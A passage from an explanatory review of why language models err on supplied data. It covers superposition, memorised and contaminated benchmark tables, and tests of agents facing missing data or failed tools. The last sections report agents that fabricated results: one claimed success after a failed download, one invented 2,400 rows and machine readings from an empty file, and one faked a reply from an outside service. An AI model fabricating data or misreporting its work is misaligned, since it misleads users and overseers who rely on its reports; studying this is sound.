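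The columns of $W$ are the feature directions and $b$ holds the biases. In one experiment the network had five dimensions for 20 features, each 0.7 times as important to the training score as the one before. When all the features were always active, the network represented only the five most important. As the features became active less often, it represented more of them, first in opposite pairs and then in more complicated shapes. A version without the ReLU never represented more features than it had dimensions. Elhage and colleagues suggested that real networks might be noisy simulations of much larger ones, but cautioned that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

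Later toy models have complicated this account. Shi and colleagues describe work by Prieto and colleagues (2026) in which features that often occur together came to have similar directions, so that each helped the network reconstruct the other. The pentagon has a mild version of this effect, since features 1 and 2 raise each other's readings. Interference can therefore help or harm, depending on which features occur together.

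Lecomte and colleagues (2024) weakened an early argument for superposition, that single neurons in real networks often respond to several unrelated things. They found that this also happens in networks with enough dimensions for every feature. Rotating a set of perpendicular feature directions by 45 degrees can make a neuron respond to more than one feature, even though the directions still don't overlap. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the feature directions themselves, requiring that they overlap and that some decoder can recover the features' strengths.

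### Memorised examples in superposition

Elhage and colleagues trained their networks on unlimited inputs. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023), Henighan, Carter and colleagues trained similar networks on small, fixed datasets. These networks overfitted, reconstructing their training examples well and new examples badly. Their feature directions looked disordered, but the activation vectors of the training examples spread out like the corners of a regular polygon. Each network had in effect given a direction to every example instead of every feature. Networks trained on enough data represented features again.

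This result links superposition to memorisation. If a network stores individual items in overlapping directions, recalling one item could produce a false signal of another. The change from storing examples to storing general features resembles a shift that Morris and colleagues later found in larger models. However, they measured how many bits the models stored, not how the models arranged them. It is still a conjecture that a large language model stores items such as thousands of bibliographic references in superposition.

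### When recovery is exact and when it is not

Overlap does not always cause errors. Compressed sensing is the study of how to recover a signal from fewer measurements than it has unknowns. Suppose a layer has $d$ features, of which at most $k$ are active at once. If the feature directions meet certain conditions, an algorithm that searches for a sparse explanation of the activation vector can recover every feature's strength exactly. The layer needs a width of only $k \log(d/k)$, up to a constant factor, so it could hold far more features than it has dimensions. The pentagon has too few dimensions for this to work with two active features, as the collision between features 1 and 3 shows.

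A network layer, however, applies a fixed linear map followed by a simple nonlinearity instead of running a search algorithm. Shi and colleagues cite a proof by Garg and colleagues (2026) that the width a single linear map needs grows almost with the square of $k$. Doubling the number of active features therefore roughly doubles the width needed for a search algorithm but roughly quadruples the width needed for a linear map.

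Noise also makes features with overlapping representations easier to confuse. If two features' directions are 10 degrees apart, the activation vectors for each feature alone differ by only 0.17, so an error of 0.09 can make one look like the other. If the directions are at right angles, the vectors differ by 1.41, so confusing them takes an error of 0.71. Without noise, an ideal decoder would distinguish the features in both cases.

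*Adversarial Concept Search* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) bases its predictions on this point. They argue that trained models decode imperfectly, and prove a bound for linear decoding. If each direction used for reading is off by at most $\eta$, the extra error is at most $\eta$ times a quantity that is larger when the directions of the active features are close together. The actual error could be smaller than this bound, so the argument needed testing.

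### A score for interference

Lu and colleagues wanted to predict errors on a question without giving the model that question. They measure the activation vectors for its component concepts separately, then compute a score that they call compositional interference:

$$\text{CI} = \max_{i \in S}\; \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{j \in S,\, j \neq i} |\cos(a_i, a_j)|$$

$S$ is the set of features relevant to the question and $a_i$ is the estimated direction of feature $i$. The score depends on the feature that overlaps most with the others. For a pair of features, it is half the absolute cosine of the angle between their directions. In the pentagon, features 1 and 2 score 0.15 and features 1 and 3 score 0.40, which matches the order of difficulty in the table. However, the absolute value doesn't distinguish helpful from harmful overlap, so the score could be misleading for pairs that reinforce each other.

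The first tests used SCAN, an artificial language of commands such as "jump twice". Lu and colleagues trained small transformers with 8 to 64 dimensions on between 4% and 80% of the possible commands, then tested them on held-out commands. Except for those that failed or succeeded on almost every command, the networks were more likely to fail on commands with higher interference scores. The correlation between the score and a correct answer was weak for individual commands, from −0.04 to −0.28.

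Researchers can inspect all of SCAN's training data, so Lu and colleagues could check whether the score merely reflected how often words appeared there, alone or together. The score correlated more strongly with failure than either count did in 11 of 13 settings, and the pattern generally held among commands with the same number of concepts.

They also trained networks on identical data with different random seeds and kept the 75 that still made enough errors to study. If the score captures the geometry of a particular network, it should predict that network's errors better than the other networks' scores do. It was only slightly better. Ranked from worst to best, a network's own score came 42nd out of 75 on average, compared with 38th by chance. Most of what the score predicts is therefore common to networks trained on the same data.

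### Two facts that a model cannot combine

The next experiment used questions that require two facts, such as the birth year of the author of *1984*. Lu and colleagues kept only questions for which the model could answer both parts separately, here who wrote *1984* and when George Orwell was born. So every error was a failure to combine two facts the model knew. The table shows that such failures were very common.

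| Model | Questions failed | Ranking score | Correlation per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78% | 0.87 | −0.21 |
| OLMo-7B | 79% | 0.84 | −0.15 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 60% | 0.70 | −0.21 |

The ranking score measures how well ranking questions by interference places failures ahead of successes. A random order would score about the same as the failure rate, so interference improved on it by between 5 and 10 percentage points. Lu and colleagues also grouped Llama's questions into bins by interference and found a correlation of −0.855 between interference and the average accuracy of each bin. The correlation was similarly strong for the other two models.

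The correlation is −0.855 across bins but only −0.21 across individual questions, because averaging within a bin removes most of the variation between questions. Interference is a good guide to which groups of questions are hardest, so it could help a tester choose difficult ones. But it explains only about 4% of the variation in whether Llama answers a particular question correctly, which would make it a poor way to decide whether to trust a given answer.

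The result also depends on a correction for question type. Activation vectors cluster by type of question, and the clusters differ in average angle and accuracy. Lu and colleagues subtract each cluster's average vector before measuring angles. Without that step, Llama's per-question correlation changes sign, to +0.18. The correction is reasonable, because even without it, higher interference went with lower accuracy within individual clusters, but raw angles from different kinds of questions are evidently not comparable.

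### Facts that a model knows in English

Lu and colleagues treated recall in another language as a similar problem, in which a model has to combine a fact with a language. They took the direction for the fact from an English prompt, such as "the capital of Spain is", and estimated a set of directions for each language from ordinary text. They could then predict, without translating any questions, which facts a model would fail to recall in Spanish.

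For Llama-3.2-3B, the predictions beat chance in all ten languages. The gain was largest in Dutch, with a ranking score of 0.42 against a failure rate of 0.22, and smallest in Korean, at 0.77 against 0.71. For Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, the predictions beat chance in nineteen of twenty combinations of model and language, though the gain for Llama-2 in Japanese was too small to be statistically significant. The exception was Qwen in Chinese. Lu and colleagues suggest that Qwen, which was trained on a lot of Chinese text, may store some facts directly in Chinese and so have nothing to combine. This explanation would fit their theory, but they did not test it.

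The experiments show that the geometry of separate concepts helps predict errors on their combinations. They do not show that interference causes those errors, because Lu and colleagues did not change the angles between concepts in a trained language model and observe the effect. Pairs of concepts with similar directions might be difficult for another reason, such as rarity in the training data, which researchers can seldom measure for real models. The study also did not include reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. These models might avoid the problem by splitting a question into two parts, or their errors might build up over many steps.

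### When the wrong association wins

A model can also answer incorrectly when it has learned the relevant facts, because a stronger association from training outweighs the evidence in the question. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a question asking whether Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart recorded for Warner Bros. but did not play with the All-Stars. The second clue rules out Clapton, but the model picked him, perhaps because its training data linked him more strongly with the record label.

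Tong and colleagues call the competing associations keys. In simplified form, they model the odds of a right answer as

$$\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \propto \frac{\pi(k_r)}{\pi(k_w)} \cdot \frac{P(x \mid k_r)}{P(x \mid k_w)}$$

where $k_r$ and $k_w$ are the right and wrong keys, $\pi$ is how common each was in training, and $P(x \mid k)$ is how strongly the question's wording $x$ goes with that key. To take invented numbers, if the wrong key was five times as common but the wording fits the right one three times as well, the odds are 3 to 5 and the model will usually be wrong.

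To test the first factor, Tong and colleagues invented 50 pairs of people with shared facts and further trained three models on texts about them. They varied how much more often one shared fact appeared with one person than with the other. As the imbalance grew, each model more strongly preferred the more frequent pairing. On a scale based on log-probabilities, this preference rose from 0.03 to 0.23 for a Qwen2.5 model and from 0.01 to 0.56 for a Ministral-3 model, but much less for a Llama-3.2 model. Because the researchers controlled the training data, the experiment provides causal evidence, which the studies of geometry lack, that frequency shifts a model's answers.

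A second experiment measured how blanking out single keywords in questions about scientists affected the answers. Individual keywords had a large influence on both right and wrong answers, so a strong association is not in itself a sign of error. Keywords pulled in opposite directions more often for wrong answers (19.3% of keyword pairs) than for right ones (13.7%).

Competition of this kind does not require superposition, because two associations can compete for the output even if their directions are at right angles. Tong and colleagues did not measure these angles. Competition and interference from superposition could also occur together, in which case training frequency would determine the strength of each signal and the angle between their directions would determine how much they interfere.

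Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Semantics Tracing*, also attribute errors to associations from training. They traced how a model's interpretation changes from layer to layer. One small model was given a prompt in which "river" shows that "bank" means a riverbank. Its interpretation shifted from words about water in the middle layers to words about money in the final ones, and its answer followed the financial meaning. In another example, a description of the little-known entrepreneur Elon Ganor led a model to Elon Musk.

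Bhatia and colleagues measured what share of the activation vector's alignment was with words that fit the context. In the final layer, this share correlated with the error rate at −0.863. The correlation is less impressive because a model computes its output directly from the final layer and the researchers already knew which words were right, so a low share there is close to a restatement of the wrong answer. The change in earlier layers is more informative, but the evidence comes from four models with at most about one billion parameters and from prompts that the researchers designed to be ambiguous. They also used a language model to judge how faithful their explanations were.

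### Truth directions and competing features

Superposition may make some features hard to read, and truth might be one of them. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, looked for a single direction that separates true statements from false ones in 14 models of roughly 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. The method uses pairs such as "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet." and finds the main direction in which their activation vectors differ. Vicidomini took the vectors at the full stop so that both sentences ended in the same token. Without the full stop, the measurement partly picked up the difference between the words "star" and "planet".

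In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the direction separated true from false with a score of 0.94 on 45 pairs of common facts, where chance is 0.5. The score was 0.79 on a harder set of facts, only 32% of which the model could reproduce. Vicidomini attributes the overlap between true and false on unknown facts to superposition, and argues that the information about truth is still present but spread over many directions.

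The data give this interpretation little support. If the information were spread across the directions, a probe that uses all of them at once should recover it. Vicidomini's full probe scored 0.99 on the common facts but only 0.85 on the harder ones, so it lost almost as much accuracy as the single direction did. The simpler explanation is that the model has not learned many of these facts and so holds little information about whether they are true. A nonlinear decoder might still find more, which would be consistent with Shi and colleagues' analysis.

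Vicidomini also reports that, within a family of models, the gap between the probe and the single direction narrows as knowledge increases, but the published figures include exceptions. The instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B reproduced slightly fewer facts than the base version, 34% against 36%, but its gap was much smaller, 0.007 against 0.098. Of the two Granite models, the one that reproduced more facts had a slightly larger gap.

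Other researchers look for the features directly with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild a model's activation vectors from a few active units, each of which they hope corresponds to one feature. *Ghost Tracks* (ICML 2026) follows these units across a model's layers. Factual answers tended to have one dominant unit, whereas hallucinations tended to have several briefly active, competing units, none clearly dominant. *HalluSAE* (2026) reports that a few highly influential units account for most of the signal.

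Competition between units detects hallucinations much better in some models than in others. On a standard set of questions, the *Ghost Tracks* detector scored 0.90 for Phi-2, 0.72 for GPT-2 Medium and 0.65 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. *Ghost Tracks* describes its evidence as preliminary and correlational.

An autoencoder's units may not match the model's own features either. Shi and colleagues report that an autoencoder can split one feature into several units, which might look like competition. They also cite a test in which autoencoders whose directions were close to their random starting points scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several evaluations.

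### Familiar names and the decision to answer

Interference and competing associations may explain why a model gives a particular wrong answer, but not why it answers instead of abstaining. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) traced this decision in the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku. It reported that features for being unable to answer were active by default, and that other features, active for familiar names, suppressed them. When asked which sport Michael Jordan played, the model answered because the familiar name suppressed the default features. For Michael Batkin, an invented name, the default features stayed active and the model declined to answer.

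The researchers then artificially activated the familiarity features for Michael Batkin, and the model made up an answer. They think some ordinary hallucinations happen the same way, when a name is familiar enough to suppress the default but the model lacks the relevant fact. For example, when asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write.

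In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues had found something similar in Google's Gemma 2 models. Strengthening one direction made a model more likely to invent facts about unknown people, films and places, while strengthening another made it refuse to answer questions about known ones. In *H-Neurons* (2025), Gao and colleagues identified a small set of neurons, fewer than 0.1% of a model's total, whose activity predicted hallucinations. Altering these neurons changed how readily the model went along with users' requests, including those based on a false premise.

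These interventions make the evidence for familiarity circuits stronger than the evidence that interference causes false statements. The circuits also fit the wide variation in guessing between models better than memory or geometry does, since later training could change how easily a familiar name suppresses the default without changing what the model has stored. But the explanation is incomplete, because the Anthropic researchers studied selected prompts and their method leaves part of the model's computation unexplained.

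The two accounts are compatible. Familiarity is also a feature with a direction, so interference could produce a false reading of it. An unknown author who shares a surname and a field with a famous one might therefore register as familiar, although none of these experiments tested this.

### From recall to data analysis

Superposition remains a hypothesis about large language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, lists it among the field's "core hypotheses". It is hard to confirm because nobody has a list of a large model's features to count. Researchers at Anthropic fitted a sparse autoencoder with up to 33.5 million units to one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, and changing selected units altered the model's output in the expected ways. But the researchers chose the number of units, so it does not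 measure how many features the layer represents.

Two other findings suggest superposition. Shi and colleagues describe a study by Gurnee and colleagues (2023) in which three neurons together identified one compound word almost perfectly, although each also responded to unrelated phrases. Gurnee and colleagues took this as a sign of superposition but did not try to show that there were more features than neurons. Liu and colleagues (2025) found that the loss of several open models falls as width increases, at about the rate a toy model of superposition predicts. Their analysis treated each token as a feature and examined only the last part of the network, which converts activations into words.

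Lu and colleagues and the other groups tested recall, artificial commands and ambiguous words, not work on a supplied table, so applying their findings to data analysis is an extrapolation. In the hospital example, if the directions for "telephoned patients" and "all patients" were close together, interference could lead the agent to report the overall readmission rate as the rate for the telephoned group.

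Researchers could test this prediction with the existing interference score. They would measure the angles between a model's representations of different group or column names, then give the model many tables and count how often it swaps the values belonging to those names. If interference contributes, swaps should be more frequent between names whose representations point in similar directions. Such names usually have similar meanings too, and a model might confuse them for that reason alone. A stronger experiment would push two of the directions apart inside the model and check whether the swaps became rarer.

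## Experiments that set the supplied data against what the model remembers

Researchers can also detect the influence of training on a model without examining its internals, by changing the data it receives. When a table agrees with common knowledge, a right answer does not show whether the model used the table or recalled the answer from training. Some experiments therefore supply data that conflict with the usual pattern, and others disguise a famous dataset. If the answer matches the usual pattern instead of the data, or accuracy falls when the dataset is disguised, something learned in training has affected the result.

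### Business processes that run backwards

*Knowledge-Driven Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Kourani, Antonov and colleagues, 2025) studies output that contradicts the supplied evidence because the model's general knowledge overrides it. The paper uses process modelling, in which a language model turns a description or log of a company's work into a formal diagram of which steps follow which. Most companies handle orders and complaints in similar ways, so the standard sequences probably appear many times in the model's training data.

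The experiment used four processes of 8 to 24 steps, each in a standard, a reversed and a shuffled version. The reversed sales process, for example, begins with the order confirmation and ends with the customer's first inquiry. The shuffled version keeps the shape of the diagram but assigns the step names at random. Ten models received each version both as a written description and as a summary of an event log, which records the steps in the order they happened. The prompt also listed all the step names, so the models only had to work out the order.

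Kourani and colleagues scored each diagram from 0 to 1 for its similarity to the standard, reversed and shuffled processes. They counted a hallucination when a diagram made from altered evidence was most similar to the standard process, ignoring diagrams that scored below 0.1 on all three. They ran the experiment twice, the second time with an instruction to disregard background knowledge and rely entirely on the input. The table shows the average score for similarity to the correct process across the ten models. Each hallucination count is out of 80 (ten models, four processes and two altered versions).

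| Input and prompt | Standard | Reversed | Shuffled | Hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description, ordinary prompt | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 27 |
| Description, strict prompt | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 13 |
| Event log, ordinary prompt | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 20 |
| Event log, strict prompt | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 10 |

The shuffled processes are the best evidence that expectations caused the errors. They have exactly the same structure as the standard processes, so they are no more complicated, yet the average score for descriptions fell from 0.54 to 0.21. When the sales log showed the steps in reverse order, five of the ten models still produced a diagram that matched the standard process perfectly with the ordinary prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so even with the strict prompt.

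The strict prompt is worth using because it halved the number of hallucinations, but it did not help every model. On event logs, it raised o3's average score from 0.65 to 0.82 and lowered Grok 3 Fast's from 0.53 to 0.49. A model's score on standard descriptions was a poor guide to its scores on reversed and shuffled ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on standard descriptions, at 0.80, but only 0.33 on reversed and 0.11 on shuffled ones. o4-mini scored 0.53, 0.64 and 0.50 respectively.

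The study covers only four processes, and newer models have since replaced the ones it tested. The models read each log as text, whereas a data-analysis agent could run a program that reconstructs the order of the steps from the log alone. So the results apply most directly to the parts of an analysis where a model reads the evidence itself, such as documentation, notes or printed output.

### Famous tables in disguise

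The standard order of a sales process is a general pattern. A model can also memorise a particular table, especially one that appears in thousands of tutorials, such as the passenger list of the *Titanic*. Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024), in *Elephants Never Forget*, devised four tests for this and applied them to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4:

- The header test supplies the first rows of a file and asks for the next ones, word for word.
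- The row completion test does the same from a random place in the file.
- The feature completion test supplies a row without one distinctive value, such as a name or a measurement with many decimal places, and asks for that value.
- The first token test asks only for the first token of the next row, and compares the model's accuracy with that of always guessing the most common token.

A model cannot consistently reproduce random measurements it has never seen, so reproducing them is strong evidence of memorisation. GPT-4 could generate all of two famous tables, Iris (measurements of flowers) and Wine. For Adult, a table of incomes from the US census, both models reproduced the opening rows but not random later ones. Failing to reproduce a table proves little, because the model may have memorised it even if the prompt does not elicit it.

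Bordt and colleagues then tested whether memorisation inflates test scores. They gave the models 20 example rows and asked them to predict the outcome for another row, such as whether a passenger survived. They presented each dataset in four formats. The "original" format kept the published values. The "perturbed" format changed a few irrelevant digits and obscured names and identifiers. The "task" format also reworded the column names and categories without changing their meaning. The "statistical" format replaced the column names with X1, X2 and so on and rescaled the numbers. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy on two memorised datasets and on two that showed no sign of memorisation.

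| Dataset | Original | Perturbed | Task | Statistical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic (memorised) | 96% | 82% | 80% | 65% |
| Wine (memorised) | 96% | 95% | 87% | 90% |
| ACS Income (new) | 78% | 78% | 77% | 57% |
| FICO credit data (private) | 67% | 67% | 68% | 59% |

On the original *Titanic* data, GPT-4 easily beat logistic regression, which scored 79%. Most of that lead disappeared when the data were disguised with changes that should not have affected accuracy. Such changes lowered accuracy by an average of 6 percentage points across the memorised datasets but had no significant effect on new data.

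A comparison by date gave an even clearer result. GPT-4 predicted the next daily value of the NASDAQ stock index from the previous 20. Its typical error was 0.07% for 2020, which its training data covered, and 1.30% for 2022, which the data did not cover. Repeating the previous day's value gave an error of 1.20% for 2022. Some years are harder to predict than others, but 20 past values could hardly support a forecast accurate to 0.07%.

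### Contaminated benchmarks

A benchmark is contaminated when its test data were also in the model's training data, so a high score may reflect recall. Studies have found that contamination is more common, and harder to detect, than tests for word-for-word matches suggest.

Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, used multiple-choice questions instead of recitation. A model had to pick either the missing values of a row from five options or the one genuine row out of five. They repeated the questions on three altered copies of each table. They made one copy by drawing every column independently, which destroyed the links within rows, another by exchanging the values within each column, and the third by replacing names and categories with codes. They called a table contaminated for a model if the model did significantly better than random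 guessing on the real version.

By this rule, four of eight well-known tables were contaminated for most or all of the models: Titanic, Adult, Iris, and a table of credit card defaults. On Adult, five models that completely failed the verbatim tests did better than chance on the multiple-choice questions.

The rule is too generous, however, because a model that has never seen the *Titanic* list could still infer that a passenger called "Mr" was male. Replacing the words with codes would remove that clue and also stop the model from using any memory of the table, so a fall in accuracy on the coded copy does not show which one the model relied on. Silvestri and colleagues treat a win over random guessing as the weakest grade of evidence, and also compare the models with guesses based on how common each value is, but neither kind of guess uses the links between columns. The method also cannot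 prove that a model has never seen a table. It found nothing for a table of mushrooms that has been public since 1981.

When the training data are public, researchers can search them directly for test data. In *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models*, Gorla and Puduppully (2026) searched the training data of Tabula-8B, a language model trained on millions of tables to predict missing values. They found contamination in eight of the ten test datasets on which it scored best. Tabula-8B had scored 99.6% on one of these, a dataset on women's employment in the US, and all 753 of its test rows were in the training data with their answers, some under different column names.

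Any check that compares rows would miss another case. The task was to predict the day of the week of an exercise session from details that included its date. The training data did not contain the exercise records, but it did contain 844 records in unrelated tables that paired one of the test dates, 30 November 2021, with "Tuesday". The model could have recalled the answer instead of calculating it.

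Gorla and Puduppully also trained a comparison model on general instructions and the answer format, but not on the collection of tables. On 12 stock-market and other financial datasets, Tabula-8B beat always guessing the most common answer by 66 percentage points, compared with 48 for the comparison model. On 14 other datasets, the two models' leads over that baseline were almost identical, at 6.5 and 6.7 points. Tabula-8B's advantage over the comparison model was thus confined to the kind of data that websites copy most widely. The search covered only the highest-scoring datasets, so it does not show how common contamination is in the rest.

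Commercial models show similar signs of memorisation. *Limited Reference, Reliable Generation* (2025) reports that GPT-4o recovered the column names of a public heart-disease dataset and produced realistic rows for it. *The Mighty ToRR* (2025), a benchmark of reasoning about tables, presents each question in 35 formats so that a model cannot succeed by recognising one wording, but contamination remains possible. A score on a public dataset is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent will analyse a private one.

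### Recall and analysis in a survey of 125 countries

Powdthavee and Geiger (2026) combined several of these checks in *Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action*. In a survey, people in 125 countries had said whether they would give 1% of their household income to fight global warming, and had estimated what share of their compatriots would do so. Four models had to predict each country's average estimate. The fullest prompt included the country's name, statistics on its population, economy and climate, and the share of people willing to give.

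Claude 3.5 Haiku had the smallest average error, 5.1 percentage points, but this was only slightly better than the 5.4 points from predicting the global average of 41.3% for every country. Given only the country's name, Claude was off by 7.6 points, and its predictions had almost no correlation with the true values.

Powdthavee and Geiger then swapped the statistics of rich and poor countries in the prompts but kept the names, which changed the average errors by less than one point. When they replaced high willingness figures with low ones and vice versa, every model's error rose, and Llama 4 Maverick's correlation with the truth fell from 0.51 to 0.06. The predictions therefore depended much more on the supplied willingness figure than on the country's name.

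Powdthavee and Geiger also named the survey and asked the models to recall its published results. Claude Haiku 4.5, whose training data extend past the publication date, was off by 8.0 points, worse than the fixed guess. The researchers compare this with Claude 3.5 Haiku's 5.1 points, but the fixed guess is the fairer comparison, because Claude 3.5 Haiku is a different model and Claude Haiku 4.5's own error with the full prompt was 8.3 points.

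The last check compared models trained before and after the survey appeared. Claude 3 Haiku, trained before, had an error of 7.3 points, and Claude Haiku 4.5, trained after, had an error of 8.3. The error was also larger for the later Llama model, at 6.8 points compared with 5.2. This comparison would be weak by itself because models of different generations differ in many ways, but like the other checks, it gave little sign of recall.

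Ruling out recall did not show that the models had analysed the data well. Without the willingness figure, none of the four models made predictions that clearly correlated with the truth, so the other statistics contributed almost nothing. A simple regression on the willingness figure alone had an error of 4.0 points, smaller than any of the models' errors.

### A distance of 392 kilometres

An agent can also fill a gap in the supplied data from memory, without any conflict between the two. Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues (2026), in *From FAIR to AWARE*, catalogue 28 incidents in four AI systems that they built for climate and environmental data. In one, a system that answers questions about local climate described an inland city as "approximately 392 kilometres from the nearest coastline". The supplied data did not include this distance, and Kuznetsov and colleagues conclude that the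 model produced it from what it had learned in training.

The figure was roughly right, but it was still a fabrication because the system had neither measured the distance nor looked it up. A reader could not distinguish it from the surrounding numbers that did come from data. Checking it against a map would probably not have revealed the problem, and the same behaviour could produce a badly wrong number for a less familiar city. Kuznetsov and colleagues recommend labelling every number with its source. Their catalogue illustrates kinds of failure but does not estimate how often they occur.

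### When prior knowledge helps

An analyst without prior knowledge would miss obvious mistakes. If the hospital's table gave a patient's age as 212, the arithmetic would not reveal the error, but anyone who knows how long people live would notice it. Column names also carry useful meaning. When Bordt and colleagues removed the names and the natural scale of the numbers from the new ACS Income data, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 77% to 57%. Memorisation cannot explain that loss, so the drop shows how much the model's general knowledge had contributed.

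Models do not reliably use this knowledge to question data. In *Act As a Real Researcher*, Wang, Lv and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review a manuscript whose invented results all ended in the same decimal digits, which would be very unlikely in real measurements. Of 16 combinations of model and agent software, only Claude Opus 4.7 running in Claude Code noticed the pattern. The same model missed it in another agent program, so having the relevant knowledge was evidently not enough.

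Prior knowledge can also hide an error by making it seem reasonable. In another incident from Kuznetsov and colleagues' catalogue, a program had swapped latitude and longitude for more than two years, so it retrieved species from the wrong part of the world. When a deep-sea fish appeared in the data for an inland garden, the model's explanation was that the fish "signals proximity to marine systems".

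The safest way to use prior knowledge is to flag a suspicious value without changing it. An agent that finds an age of 212 should report it and leave the correction to someone who can check the patient's record, because replacing it with 21 would be a guess, even if a sensible one.

Estimation is different, because statisticians often pull uncertain estimates towards a typical value on purpose, though they use a stated formula. This adjustment can hide unusual cases, which are often what an analyst is looking for. In the climate study, Claude 3.5 Haiku's predictions varied only about half as much between countries as the real answers did, which kept its average error low but hid the unusual countries.

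### What the tests show about causes

When researchers change only the data and the answer changes, they know the data caused the change but not which part of the model was responsible. The model could have failed on the reversed sales process because a stronger association dominated, as in the competition between keys that Tong and colleagues describe, or because it fell back on a likely guess when the text was confusing. None of these experiments measured activations, so they neither support nor refute superposition as a cause. Limited storage is an unlikely explanation for the *Titanic* result, since the problem there was that the model had stored the table.

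Disguising a dataset also removes useful meaning along with memories, so a fall in accuracy can overstate the effect of memorisation. The design of Bordt and colleagues suggests a correction, which is to subtract the fall on a comparable new dataset:

$$\text{effect of memory} \approx (A_{\text{known}} - A'_{\text{known}}) - (A_{\text{new}} - A'_{\text{new}})$$

$A$ is accuracy on the original data and $A'$ is accuracy on the disguised data. In the statistical format, GPT-4 lost 31 points on Titanic and 21 on ACS Income, so memory accounts for about 10 points. In the perturbed format, it lost 14 points on Titanic and none on ACS Income, which puts the effect of memory at 14 points. These are rough estimates, since the two datasets differ in other ways too.

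### Tests to run on an analysis

A user doesn't need access to an agent's weights to run similar tests on it. The table shows these tests for the hospital example, in which 15% of telephoned patients and 25% of the others came back.

| Test | Result if the agent uses the data | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Rename the columns and recode the categories, with a key that explains them | The same rates, 15% and 25% | Different rates |
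| Swap "yes" and "no" in the telephone column | 25% for telephoned patients and 15% for the others | The agent still reports fewer readmissions among telephoned patients |
| Name the dataset and ask for its rows or results without supplying the file | The agent abstains | It reproduces real values |
| Repeat the task on data newer than the training cutoff, or never published | Similar accuracy | Much lower accuracy |
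| Compare the predictions with a fixed guess or a simple regression | The agent does better | It does no better |

Swapping the labels is the most useful of these for private data, because the user knows in advance exactly how the answer should change. The user should run the test on a copy of the file, and more than once, since an agent's answers vary between runs. The user should also check the written conclusions as well as the numbers. An agent that runs code will probably calculate the swapped rates correctly, but its conclusions might then dismiss them because they contradict the expectation that telephone calls help.

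Web search has to be off for the test with new data, or the agent may find published results that were not in its training data. The new data should also be about as difficult as the old, which the user can check by running the same simple regression on both.

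## Experiments in which the data are missing or the tool fails

In the experiments on altered and disguised tables, the model always had data. In practice, a file may be empty, a database may time out, or a download may stop halfway. The agent should then find the data elsewhere or report that it cannot finish. Researchers can cause these failures on purpose. Because they know what the agent received, they can tell when it has made up a result.

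*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) tested agents on 200 simple reading, writing and searching tasks with faults such as broken or missing tools. It describes an agent that failed to download a file, wrote a substitute, saved it and reported success to the user. Three studies from 2026 compared conditions that differed in only one respect, so their results are evidence about what causes fabrication.

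### A sensor file with no readings

*SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) gave seven models 33 research tasks, each designed to tempt them to cheat. Three tasks covered each of 11 kinds of misconduct, such as inventing missing data, treating a correlation as a cause and quietly replacing a required tool. The models ran as agents that could execute code and read and write files. An agent ended a task by calling "done" or "quit", with "quit" meant for tasks it could not complete.

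The researchers then compared each report and its execution trace with a checklist they had written in advance. They found explicit misconduct in 36 of 231 runs (15.6%). The figure rises to 34.2% if runs with only poor methods or incomplete work are also counted. Kimi 2.5 Pro committed misconduct in 12 of its 33 runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one.

In one task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to recommend maintenance for industrial machines using a file that was supposed to contain vibration and temperature readings. The file had nine column headings and no rows, but the model reported that it had loaded 2,400 rows. It gave a bearing temperature of 62.3°C, named four machines that did not appear in the file, and drew up a maintenance schedule. In another task, Qwen3.5 had no access key for the outside AI service that its instructions required it to use. It wrote a fake reply from the service, including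 a message number and usage statistics, and delivered its analysis as if the service had responded. Checking only that the reply file existed would not have revealed the fabrication.

Problems occurred in 95% of the runs that restricted the agent's tools and 81% of those with missing data. No problems occurred in the runs that tested whether agents would tune a model on test data or report only flattering metrics. Yang and colleagues conclude that models have learned the explicit rules of data science better than they have learned when to stop.

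The tasks may be another reason for the difference. The paper says that admitting failure is the only correct response in every scenario, yet an agent could honestly complete several of them. For example, it could pass the tasks about metrics by discussing the bad results along with the good. The overall figure of 34.2% therefore averages possible and impossible tasks, and the missing-data tasks are a better test of what agents do when they should stop.

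### Pressure to finish

The main test put the agents under heavy pressure. Their instructions said that nobody would answer questions, and the list of forbidden actions included "Stopping or giving up due to errors, missing data, or uncertainty". The results are therefore a poor guide to how often agents misbehave under ordinary instructions. *Diagnostic Foundation for Evaluating LLMs' Research Integrity as Co-Scientists* (2026), which tests models' decisions without a full agent system, reports that models made mistakes in about a third of decisions under the strongest of its five levels of pressure.

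Yang and colleagues repeated the three missing-data tasks with and without the instructions that created the pressure, running each model three times on each task. The table shows how many of the 21 runs per task used synthetic data (data the agent generated itself), and how many did so without disclosing it.

| Task | Synthetic, with pressure | Undisclosed, with pressure | Synthetic, without pressure | Undisclosed, without pressure |
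|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor file with no rows | 18 | 10 | 16 | 2 |
| One week of electricity use, for an annual forecast | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Ocean measurements with many missing values | 18 | 3 | 17 | 0 |
| All 63 runs | 36 (57.1%) | 13 (20.6%) | 35 (55.6%) | 2 (3.2%) |

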